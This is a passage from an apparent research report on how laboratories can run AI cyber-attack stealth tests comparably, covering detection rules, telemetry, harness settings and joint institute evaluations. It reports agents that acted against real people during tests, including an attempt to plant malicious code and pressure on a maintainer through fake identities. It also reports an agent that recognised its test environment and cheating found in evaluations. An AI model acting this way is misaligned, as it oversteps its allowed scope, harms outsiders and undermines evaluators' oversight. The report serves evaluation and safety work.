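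These figures include many rules that raise only low-priority alerts, which busy analysts may never get to. When Virkud and colleagues excluded rules marked as low or medium risk, coverage fell to 25 or 26%. They also found that two products can cover the same technique without detecting the same real threats, so coverage isn't a detection rate. But the drop gives a rough idea of how much of a rule set an evaluator can exclude by counting only serious alerts.

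The same decision could change the scores in the invented test. Suppose that 4 of the 9 runs flagged by rule set B triggered only low-priority alerts. An evaluator who ignores those alerts would record 5 detections instead of 9, raising stealth among successes from 25% to 58% and the undetected success rate from 15% to 35%. Rule set B would then make the agent look stealthier than rule set A did, although B is stricter when every alert counts.

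Rule sets also change over time, even when they keep the same name. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alarm. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) reviewed nine years of changes to the public collection of Sigma rules. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times, and about 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Two laboratories using "the Sigma rules" a year apart would therefore be using different rules, and an unchanged agent could get a different score from each unless they agree on a version. The counts don't show whether the score would go up or down, because each exclusion narrows what a rule can catch while new rules widen what the collection can catch.

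Commercial endpoint protection can change much faster. Prinos and Brush ran the same automated attacker against the same lab, with the same settings, on 18 May and 20 May 2026. On the first date, Microsoft's product recorded 111 events in which it automatically restricted a user account. On the second, it recorded 991. It also took kinds of action that didn't appear in the earlier records. Prinos and Brush had switched off the product's cloud-based protection in advance because Microsoft changes that part independently, but the results still differed.

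Some of the increase may have come from the earlier tests. Alerts left over from one attack made the product treat the lab's computers as high-risk, and in early trials it shut down later attacks so quickly that several in a row produced almost no results. Prinos and Brush eventually began clearing old alerts and resetting the computers' risk ratings between experiments. The next two baseline tests recorded only 2 and 71 such events. If an evaluator tests two agents one after the other without this kind of reset, the second may get a lower stealth score simply because the first agent's alerts have already raised the computers' risk ratings.

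More alerts don't always mean that a product has detected the attack. One rule that Prinos and Brush tested, meant to catch the theft of login secrets, fired 55 times over their experiments, mostly on harmless Windows activity. An evaluator who counted any alert during a run as a detection would have credited the product for these false alarms and lowered the attacker's stealth score for something it hadn't done.

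#### Two products on the same network

AISI saw how much the choice of product matters when it tested several models on the staging copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes agents that started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that researchers shouldn't be able to read. The most capable models succeeded by combining several previously unknown flaws.

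A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. If it had been the only product in place, the stealth score among successful runs would have been 100%.

A more advanced system also monitored the platform, scanning the cloud environment from outside and using a small sensor on each machine. It correctly flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour as abnormal, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected network traffic. If the flagged behaviour came from successful runs, the stealth score must be lower, but AISI doesn't report how many runs there were or which runs the flags came from, so readers can't calculate how much lower. AISI also doesn't report whether an analyst would have recognised an attack from these flags.

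The case study is still some of the best evidence available on this point, because both products monitored the same agents. It also shows that testing with a single product can mislead. An evaluator who had only the basic product might have concluded that the agents were extraordinarily stealthy, when the test had shown only that this product couldn't detect them.

### The network under attack

*Synthetic APTs*, from June 2026, tested the same attacking model, Claude Opus 4.6, on two simulated networks. The model imitated each of five known hacking groups, and the defender was either Claude Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model called alias2-mini. Each combination ran once, for a total of 20 experiments. Both networks had the same main monitoring products.

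The attacker compromised the enterprise network in all 10 experiments, taking over between 2 and 12 computers. All 10 experiments on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. This pattern held regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which defender it faced.

The defender never noticed the attacker in 3 of the 10 enterprise experiments. Every attack there succeeded, so the undetected success rate and stealth among successes were both 30%. On the military network no attack succeeded, so the undetected success rate was 0% and stealth among successes was undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. An evaluator with access to only one of these networks would have reported an undetected success rate of either 30% or 0% for Opus 4.6.

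The military result is very weak evidence about detection. In earlier experiments on the same two networks, an AI attacker facing no defender needed about 4 hours to take over the enterprise network and about 48 hours for the military one. The attackers in *Synthetic APTs* had only about five and a half hours. They would probably have failed on the military network even without a defender, and in one of the ten experiments the defender never noticed the attack. *Synthetic APTs* attributes the difference mainly to layout. The military network keeps its sections strictly apart, while an intruder can move around the enterprise network much more freely. The two networks also differ in other ways, including how many security tools still had their original passwords, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of layout.

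Even these simple counts depend on debatable decisions. *Synthetic APTs* defines a compromise as control of the whole domain or at least three computers, and a successful defence as the loss of no more than one computer. One enterprise attack took over only two firewalls, which fits neither definition, but it counts as a compromise. Excluding it would raise the stealth rate among successful attacks from 30% to 33%. The text also mentions three experiments in which the defender never detected the attacker, while the detailed table lists four (three on the enterprise network and one on the military network). Another three have no detection time because of a crash, a defender session that ended early and a stalemate.

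Early detection was a poor guide to how much damage an attack did. The fastest detection came after 8 minutes, but that attacker went on to take over 12 computers, more than in any other experiment. In another experiment, the attacker controlled the entire domain within 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. The first attack was much less stealthy than the second by all four measures, but the company would have lost its network in both cases.

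## What must be fixed for two laboratories to run the same test?

Two laboratories run the same test only if everything that can affect the score is the same in both. In practice, they have to agree on a pinned version of each component, an exact, recorded version that both use unchanged. A copy of one particular disk is a pinned version, but "Windows with the latest patches" isn't, because it describes a different system every month.

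No two laboratories will run exactly the same test, because outside companies control some components and others depend on people. But they can fix most of the components listed.

### The network and its defences

A machine image is a complete copy of a computer's disk, including its operating system, programs, settings and patches. If both laboratories start every run from the same images, connected in the same layout, they have the same network at the same patch level. There may be a lot to copy, since *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described ranges with a variety of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

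Sensor and logging settings determine what telemetry is recorded. Suppose one laboratory records the full command that started each program and the other records only the program's name. A rule that matches suspicious commands can raise an alert in the first laboratory but never in the second, so the same agent will appear stealthier in the second. The laboratories should share the configuration files themselves and synchronise all their clocks, or the detection times will be wrong.

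Rule sets are the easiest component to fix if the rules are open. Maintainers keep collections such as Sigma in version-control software, which labels each saved state of the files (a "commit") with an identifier calculated from the contents. Two laboratories that quote the same identifier have identical rules. They also need the same version of the program that translates the rules into queries for their log-monitoring product, because a different translation can match different events.

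Alert thresholds are often stored in that product's settings, so copying the rules doesn't copy the thresholds. The settings may also determine the lowest priority that counts as an alert and how the product merges repeated alerts. In the invented test with 20 attempts, ignoring low-priority alerts more than doubled the stealth rate among successful attempts.

Laboratories can easily forget to match the simulated activity of ordinary employees. The scripts that simulate it have to log in, open files and make mistakes at the same rate in both laboratories, because this activity causes false alarms. To keep it the same, the laboratories would share the scripts, the random seed (a number that determines the scripts' "random" choices) and the simulated time of day at which the attack begins.

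Agents can also notice clues that a laboratory unintentionally leaves in its test environment, and these clues will differ between laboratories. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that recognises a testing institute might behave differently from one that takes the network for a real company.

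### Starting access and the harness

Starting access covers the agent's first machine, its accounts and passwords, and the parts of the network it can reach. An agent that begins with an employee's account can do a lot through ordinary logins, while one without an account has to break in first and leaves different telemetry. A written description of starting access isn't enough, so the laboratories also need to check what the starting machine can actually reach. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error in Zero Energy, a router fault, gave the model a head start.

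Both laboratories also need to give the agent the same instructions, word for word. An agent told to stay hidden is taking a different test from one told only to fetch a file.

Laboratories first have to agree on what "harness" means. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, uses "AI testing harness" for all the controls, tooling, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure around a test. In a narrower sense, the harness is only the software around the model, but even that has many settings.

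McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give a useful example of how to specify harness settings. They ran six models on five benchmarks, none of them about hacking, with one simple harness. The harness replaced earlier parts of the conversation with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens. It allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per model call and up to 999 submitted answers per run, and ended a run if the model kept submitting the same answer. Settings like these could easily affect a stealth score. For instance, if a summary leaves out a failed login, the agent may repeat it and set off another alert.

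The harness also controls what feedback the agent gets on its progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the harness showed the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. Designers of stealth tests must similarly choose whether to tell the agent when it has set off an alert. Either choice is defensible, since real intruders sometimes find out and sometimes don't, but both laboratories have to make the same one.

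### Token budgets

The best evidence on token budgets comes from McFadyen and colleagues' reanalysis of two sets of AISI hacking results. One covered ten models on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. The other covered five models on *The Last Ones*, with a limit of 100 million. Each model attempted each task five times. All ten models were still improving on the puzzles when they reached the limit, as were three of the five on *The Last Ones*. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seemed unable to get any further, and Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score.

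To decide whether a model was "still improving", they calculated:

- Rate at the limit = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2)

This gives the percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and any rate of at least 1 counts as improvement, which is a low threshold. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a model passes if the last doubling of its budget added about 0.3 points, which on the puzzles means two extra solves in 355 runs. The finding is good evidence that higher limits would have raised the scores, but it doesn't show by how much.

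Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate the difference between old and new models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget.

Laboratories also have to agree on what their limits count. Some evaluations limit output tokens, others the number of turns or the elapsed time. AISI's limits of 50 and 100 million tokens count all the tokens the model reads and writes. Because an agent rereads much of its conversation at every step, a limit of 50 million output tokens would allow far more work than AISI's limit of 50 million.

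None of this evidence measures stealth. A larger budget gives an agent more chances to reach its goal but also more chances to set off an alert, and evaluators could follow both with a score that depends on the budget:

- Undetected success rate at budget t = runs that reached the goal within t tokens, with no detection before then / N

A laboratory that allows 100 million tokens can calculate this score at 50 million from the same runs and compare it with the score from a laboratory that set its limit at 50 million. The comparison only works if the agent doesn't know its budget, because an agent that expects to run out of tokens may hurry.

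### Internet access and AISI's incident

AISI used to give agents in its cyber tests open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In July 2026 it tested seven models on an existing range and a new one, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes how agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

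GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models took no such action in their combined 44 runs.

The incident also made the runs hard to compare with each other. In some of them, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the range without going beyond the intended task. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. An agent that inherits access from an earlier run starts from a different position. The usual estimates of chance variation also assume that runs don't affect one another, so they can't be trusted here.

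AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them, and that it could resume most of its work.

These changes were sensible, but they also changed the test. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and May, before the changes, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after them. If a later model does worse on an unchanged range, this may be because it couldn't download a tool. AISI also planned to let the new monitoring block actions outside the scope of the test, which could cut short a run that would previously have continued. Laboratories should decide in advance whether to count such a run as a failure or exclude it.

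The recorded setting for internet access can also be wrong. OpenAI reported a separate incident at Irregular in which the evaluators told models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. One fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. A laboratory should test the connection from inside the range before every series of runs.

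The safest option for a shared test is probably a closed range with a local copy, frozen on an agreed date, of the download sites that agents are likely to need, so that every agent has the same tools available. This is less realistic, since real attackers can search the whole internet, but a laboratory can measure the effect of live access separately.

### The model and the defender

A model's public name can cover more than one version. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, had to specify that their Mythos Preview data came from the newer of its two versions. The record should include the developer's identifier for the exact version, the test dates, the reasoning effort and which safeguards were on.

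If there is an active defender, the laboratories must also give it the same playbook, which is a set of written instructions on which alerts to investigate, in what order, and what it may do about them. For an AI defender, they must fix the same details as for the attacker, including its model version, harness and token budget, and when it starts work.

### Components that nobody can freeze

Files are easy to keep identical because open rules, machine images and container images (packaged programs with everything they need to run) all have identifiers that change if the contents change. The same approach works for sandboxes, the isolated environments that AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* provides for running an agent's actions. AISI has also open-sourced its testing software, Inspect, and parts of the research code behind its evaluations, so another laboratory could start from the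 same code.

Other components will change whatever the laboratories agree:

| Component | Why it changes | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial endpoint protection | The vendor updates it from the cloud | Test in both laboratories within the same few days, and run a scripted attack before and after |
| AI attackers and defenders behind a developer's interface | The developer can update or withdraw them | Run an open-weight model alongside them as a permanent yardstick |
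| Human analysts | They differ in skill, learn from experience and get tired | Use a written playbook and several analysts, and have everyone judge the same stored alerts |

The scripted attack, or reference attacker, does the same things every time, so a change in the alerts must come from the network or its defences. Prinos and Brush's automated attacker revealed in this way how much the behaviour of Microsoft's product had changed within two days. A reference attacker can detect such a change but can't undo it, so if the alerts change in the middle of a series, the laboratories have to repeat the earlier runs or report the two halves separately.

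Anybody can download and keep an open-weight model, so a laboratory could run the same model in five years. But such models trail the best closed ones. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A gap of that size seems acceptable for a yardstick, which only has to stay the same. It would be a bigger problem for a defender, because an outdated defender may make new attackers look stealthier than they would against a current one.

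The shared alerts measure the difference between the two teams of analysts, though they don't remove it. If one team confirms 90% of the true alerts and the other 70%, readers will know that some of the gap between the laboratories' stealth scores comes from the analysts.

### Storing telemetry and scoring it later

Laboratories can avoid many of these problems by separating the attack from the scoring. During the attack, they store the raw telemetry before any threshold or filter discards part of it. Afterwards, they run the stored telemetry through a rule set and note which rules raise an alert, and when. They can repeat this with other rule sets, including rules written after the attack.

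Two laboratories can also exchange their stored telemetry to find out why their scores differ. Suppose one reports an undetected success rate of 30% and the other reports 15%. Each then scores the other's telemetry with its own rules:

| | First laboratory's rules | Second laboratory's rules |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory's telemetry | 30% | 16% |
| Second laboratory's telemetry | 28% | 15% |

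Changing the rules moves the score by 13 or 14 points, while changing the telemetry moves it by only 1 or 2. The rules therefore account for nearly all of the difference, and the agents probably behaved much the same in both laboratories.

A laboratory that rescores a test later can only use what the sensors recorded. If a detection rule needs a detail they didn't record, it will never raise an alert, which makes the agent look stealthier than it was. Commercial endpoint protection is also difficult to rescore, because it makes many of its decisions on the computer during the attack. The laboratory can store the alerts the product raised, but it usually can't determine what next year's version would have done.

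A replay's most important limit is that it can't show how the agent would have reacted to being blocked. Suppose an alert at minute 12 would have led a defender to lock the agent's account. Everything in the stored telemetry after minute 12 then describes events that wouldn't have happened. The agent might have given up or found another way in.

How much the lack of a live defender matters depends on the measure. If defenders act only on alerts, the undetected success rate is the same with or without one, because a run with no alerts would have gone the same way and a run with an alert doesn't count as undetected whatever the agent did next. Stealth among successes is less reliable, because a defender can stop some of the detected attacks and so reduce the number of successes. In the invented test, rule set B flagged 9 of the 12 successful runs, for a score of 3 / 12, or 25%. If a live defender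 had stopped 5 of those 9 attacks, only 7 successes would remain and the score would be 3 / 7, or 43%, for the same agent under the same rules. Laboratories that want to know how agents respond to a defender still need some live runs.

### The case against one fixed test

If every laboratory adopted the same frozen test, it would soon be out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Zero Energy took five months to build, and even at the February rate, the length of tasks models can complete would roughly double in that time.

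AISI's ranges have aged quickly. *Cooling Tower* was still unsolved when dig.watch published *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, shortly before the newer Mythos Preview completed it. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reported that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". A frozen network also gets easier to attack even if agents become no more skilled, because researchers keep publishing flaws in its unpatched software and newer models learn about them in training.

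Developers may also tune their models to a fixed test, even unintentionally, because descriptions of a well-known test will end up in training data. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A shortcut that one model finds in a fixed test remains available to every later model unless somebody removes it, which changes the test.

Laboratories running the same test would also all fail to detect the same things. If they had all used the basic alerting product from AISI's cloud experiment, they would all have reported perfect stealth, and their matching results would have seemed to confirm each other.

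A common core test with local modules would solve much of this problem. Every laboratory would run the core on the same small range, with every component pinned, open rules and a fixed harness. Each laboratory would also run modules with its own ranges, commercial products and analysts, and score them separately. If two laboratories' results agree on the core but differ on their modules, the modules themselves probably differ. Different results on the core would mean the laboratories have a measurement problem to solve first.

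Running the core need not be expensive. Model use for 20 runs would cost about $3,400, based on the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Building and maintaining the range would cost far more, but the laboratories could share that work.

The modules deal well with blind spots, because different laboratories will have different ones. They also help detect tuning, since a model that does much better on the core than on every module has probably been tuned to the core. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a shared set-up makes results comparable but doesn't guarantee that models show everything they can do. A laboratory can therefore use the fixed harness for the core and the best one it can build for a module. The core will still become outdated, and the laboratories will have to replace it.

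### Linking an old version to a new one

When laboratories replace the core, they can keep the series going by running several agents on both versions. In an invented example, three agents each make 100 runs on each version, with these undetected success rates:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 43% |
| Agent B | 40% | 25% |
| Agent C | 20% | 11% |

The new version is harder, but scores drop by anywhere from 9 to 17 points, so subtracting a fixed number won't convert one score into the other. Odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate, work better here. Agent A's odds fall from 60 / 40 = 1.5 to 43 / 57, or about 0.75, and the other two agents' odds also fall by about half.

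Suppose a fourth agent runs only on the new version and scores 50%, or odds of 1. Its odds on the old version would have been about 2, for an estimated score of 67%. Chance variation in the three linking agents' runs alone means that estimate could range from about 58% to 74%, and the fourth agent's own runs add more uncertainty. If the odds had halved for one agent and doubled for another, no single conversion would work, and the laboratories would have to start a new series.

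The linking agents must succeed on some runs and fail on others. Zero Energy's published results would be almost useless for linking, because none of the three models did both. AISI's open-source tool optstop could help allocate the runs. AISI says it continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise.

AISI's July exercise had the right structure for linking results from an old range to a new one, because it tested seven models on both. But excluding Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models averaged only about nine runs each across both ranges, and AISI would have to exclude any runs with a faulty prompt or with access left over from an earlier agent.

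Linking results from before and after AISI changed agents' internet access is harder still, because someone would have to give agents open access again. AISI could consider doing this with the five models that took no unsanctioned action. However, 44 runs without an incident are compatible with a true incident rate of about 7%, and an incident could harm people outside the laboratory.

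## What have joint tests between institutes shown?

Government institutes have been testing AI models together since 2024. Their joint tests have shown how much a faulty test environment can distort a score, but no published joint test measured whether a defender would have noticed the agent. The tests also provide limited evidence on whether two institutes would get the same result from the same test, because the institutes have mostly pooled their work.

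In a joint assessment, institutes share the work and publish one result. In parallel tests, each institute runs the same test separately, and they compare results afterwards. Suppose two institutes each give an agent ten attempts at the same range, and it succeeds eight times at one institute and twice at the other. In parallel tests, a gap that large would prompt both institutes to look for a difference in their set-ups. A joint assessment could report only the combined 10 successes in 20 attempts, which would hide the gap from readers. However, joint assessments cost less, and each institute can catch the other's mistakes before publication.

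### The network's three exercises

The international network of government testing bodies held its first joint exercise in San Francisco in November 2024 and its second in Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that this early work found that small changes in method can have a large effect on results.

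The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the main aim as improving test methods, not ranking models.

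### The cybersecurity strand

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled Model E and Model F in the report. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis.

The agents worked on two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 tasks that turned out to be much easier. An agent solved a task by submitting the hidden flag, so institutes were unlikely to disagree about whether it had succeeded.

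The institutes first ran a common baseline so that their set-ups would match. Each agent had ten attempts at every task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running system commands and Python programs. The temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, was 0.7. Each institute then varied different settings, changing one at a time:

| Setting | Values tested | Effect on success rate |
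|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F changed little |
| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million | Almost none |
| Instructions | Two versions with extra guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | No command tools, or no Python tool | No significant effect |

The choice of puzzles mattered far more than any of these settings. In the baseline runs for the instruction tests, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its Intercode attempts and 10.5% of its Cybench attempts. Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%.

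The token result has aged badly, since AISI's later data show newer models still improving at 50 million tokens.

When the institutes took away the Python tool, the agents' success rates held up fairly well, but their behaviour changed a lot. They often found a simple workaround, such as starting Python from the command line, and on Intercode, Model E's token use rose about 13-fold and Model F's about 120-fold. In a stealth test, that much extra activity could easily change how often defenders notice the agent, even if it reaches its goal just as often.

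Repeated attempts also proved useful. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. An institute that made only one attempt per task could therefore get different results from another institute on many tasks by chance. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

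#### A difference between models, or between settings?

Model E's success rate dropped when the temperature rose above 0.85, while Model F's barely changed. But Model F could pick only from the 64 most likely next tokens, with a further cut-off for improbable ones, and Model E had no such limits. Seah and colleagues suspect that these limits protected Model F from the effects of a high temperature. If so, two laboratories could test the same model at the same temperature and still get different results because a related setting differed.

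The report also contradicts itself about which model got worse at high temperatures. Its detailed analysis identifies Model E, but its list of key findings identifies Model F, as does AISI's summary. The detailed analysis is almost certainly right, because several separate calculations in it agree, including one in which Model E's average score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

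#### Failures that came from the set-up

Some of the agents' failures had little to do with their abilities. Both agents failed Intercode's task 7 in all ten attempts. The transcripts showed that the test machine couldn't look up the address of a file the agents needed, although the researchers could open it in a web browser. In task 79, the instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", which was actually named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts.

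To find out how common such faults were, they searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases like "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found signs of a fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter:

| Intercode success rate | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Leaving out failures with signs of a fault | about 70% | about 68% |
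| If all those failures had been successes | about 72% | about 74% |

Model E's 11-point lead shrinks to about 2 points in the second row and disappears in the third. The real effect is probably smaller than the third row suggests, because "timeout" can also appear when an agent's own command runs for too long, and more capable agents could probably have solved the affected tasks another way. The calculation is also approximate because the success rates come from runs at a temperature of 1.0 and the fault counts from the standard baseline. Still, a reader who saw only the reported scores would be much more confident in Model E's lead than the transcripts justify.

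Parallel tests would probably have caught the failed download, because a laboratory with a working connection would have got a different score on task 7. They would have missed the wrong file name, because every laboratory would have copied the same instructions, lost some attempts for the same reason and taken the matching scores as a good sign. Finding a mistake like that requires reading the transcripts.

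#### The missing comparison

Three institutes ran the same baseline, but Seah and colleagues report scores by model and by benchmark, not by institute. The reported scores therefore don't show how closely the institutes' results agreed.

Their statistical analysis doesn't fill the gap because it has no term for which institute ran the test. It estimates only the effects of the model, task, token limit, tools, instructions and temperature. This is a weakness because the institutes divided the settings among themselves. If one institute had unreliable servers and ran most of the high-temperature tests, its server problems could look like an effect of temperature. The common baseline should reduce this risk, but readers can't check how well it worked without separate scores for each institute.

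The strand on fraud and leaks contains one small disagreement between institutes, over Model A, one of the agents tested. Canada's section gives its overall pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's gives 60%. The report doesn't explain the difference. One institute may have left out attempts that failed for technical reasons while the other counted them. Leaving out about one attempt in twenty would raise 57.1% to 60%.

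### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The UK and US institutes have also worked as a pair, testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its release and shortly before Moonshot planned to let anyone download it.

CAISI (2026) reports two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks. In each, the model gets a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and has to turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

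The second test was *The Last Ones*, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Each attempt had the usual limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |

One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step is a better way to compare Kimi K3 with the others. The 11.5-step gap between Kimi K3 and the best US models is large.

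As in AISI's own tests on this range, there were no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, so none of these figures measures stealth.

The assessment also doesn't show whether the two institutes would agree. It treats "UK AISI / CAISI" as a single evaluator and doesn't state how they divided the work. AISI built the range and the charts credit CAISI, but either institute, or both, could have run the ten attempts. If one institute tested Kimi K3 and the other had tested the US models earlier, differences between the institutes could explain some of the gap between the models, though probably not most of it.

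The two institutes could have learned more from the same range if each had made ten attempts and published its average. Averages of 17 and 16 steps would have been some evidence that the test gives similar results when different institutes run it. If the second institute had instead averaged 9, the two would have needed to investigate the difference before anyone relied on the comparison with US models.

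### Has any joint exercise scored detection?

None of the joint exercises that the institutes had published by early December 2026 scored detection. AISI's online publication list, which runs to late October, shows no network exercise after July 2025. South Korea and Singapore completed a joint test of agents in January 2026, but *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) describes a test of whether agents acting as assistants, rather than intruders, leak sensitive data during routine office tasks. AISI published the Zero Energy results on its own in December.

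The network has put more of its recent effort into guidance. CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations, and they reached a preliminary consensus (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026, members met in Seoul as the network completed its first guide to best practice. The guide doesn't cover agent tests, although it says many of its recommendations apply to them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guides will focus particularly on agents.

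A test of detection could still come from one of the newer partnerships between individual countries. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced in October that the two countries would explore coordinated evaluations. There may also be unpublished tests. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported in November that the American centre had stopped publishing reports, so the lack of a published test is weak evidence that the centre has not run one.

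### Lessons that carry over to stealth

Institutes that want to compare stealth scores should start from a common baseline, as the three institutes did in July 2025, and publish each laboratory's baseline result separately. The baseline has to include even settings that seem minor, because a limit on token choice may have been enough to change how a model responded to temperature.

Reading transcripts is at least as important in a stealth test, but it won't reveal every fault. When the download failed in task 7, the agent received an error message, which the researchers later found in the transcript. If a sensor on the target network stops recording, the agent gets no message and its transcript looks normal. A broken sensor also makes an agent look stealthier than it is, whereas a broken download makes it look less capable. An evaluator who gets a surprisingly high stealth score therefore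 has to check the telemetry against the transcript to confirm that the agent's actions left the records they should have.

Laboratories also need to agree on what counts as success before they start. The fraud and leaks strand showed how hard this is when there is no flag to mark success. Two AI judges assessed the agents' behaviour, and AISI reports that they disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans. This is a reason to be cautious about the unchecked verdicts of the AI judges in *StealthBench*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide from the Seoul meeting of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For stealth, the humans should include people whose job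 is to investigate alerts.

### Problems the joint tests didn't face

The guide separates how a model produces its output from how evaluators score it. It recommends that scoring always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders. Evaluators may have good reasons to vary the conditions under which a model works, for example to find out the best it can do.

In a stealth test, the detection stack determines much of the score. Under the guide's principle, two laboratories should therefore use the same sensors, rule set and thresholds, even when they use different harnesses to get the best out of an agent. This problem did not arise in the joint cyber tests because they were scored by checking a flag, which takes one line of code and gives the same result everywhere.

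An active defender, whether a person or an AI system, doesn't fit the guide's distinction. The defender's decision that an attack is under way contributes to the score, but if the defender then locks an account, that also changes what the agent does next. Laboratories can't hold the scoring fixed and vary only the agent's working conditions, because the defender affects both.

Human defenders also make it harder to repeat a test. An evaluator can reset a capture-the-flag puzzle after each attempt, but analysts who have watched nine attacks will be better prepared for the tenth. If one institute uses the same team for all ten attempts and another brings in a new team each time, the first will probably report a lower stealth score for the same agent. Teams also vary in skill, so the five attempts per task that seemed to be enough in July 2025 may be far too few for a test with human defenders.

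## What can be learned from standardised tests of antivirus software, endpoint protection and banks?

The institutes' joint tests did not cover detection, but other organisations have tested it under shared rules for years. Antivirus laboratories follow a common protocol. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the same attack against many companies' endpoint protection. European regulators have a common method for attacking banks with the banks' permission.

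All of these tests assess the defence. An antivirus laboratory, for example, runs the same malware against every product to measure how good each product is. A stealth test uses the defence as the measuring instrument, running every agent against the same detection stack to measure how well each one avoids detection. Many of the older tests' rules work just as well for stealth tests, but a few would do harm if evaluators copied them unchanged.

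### The antivirus protocol

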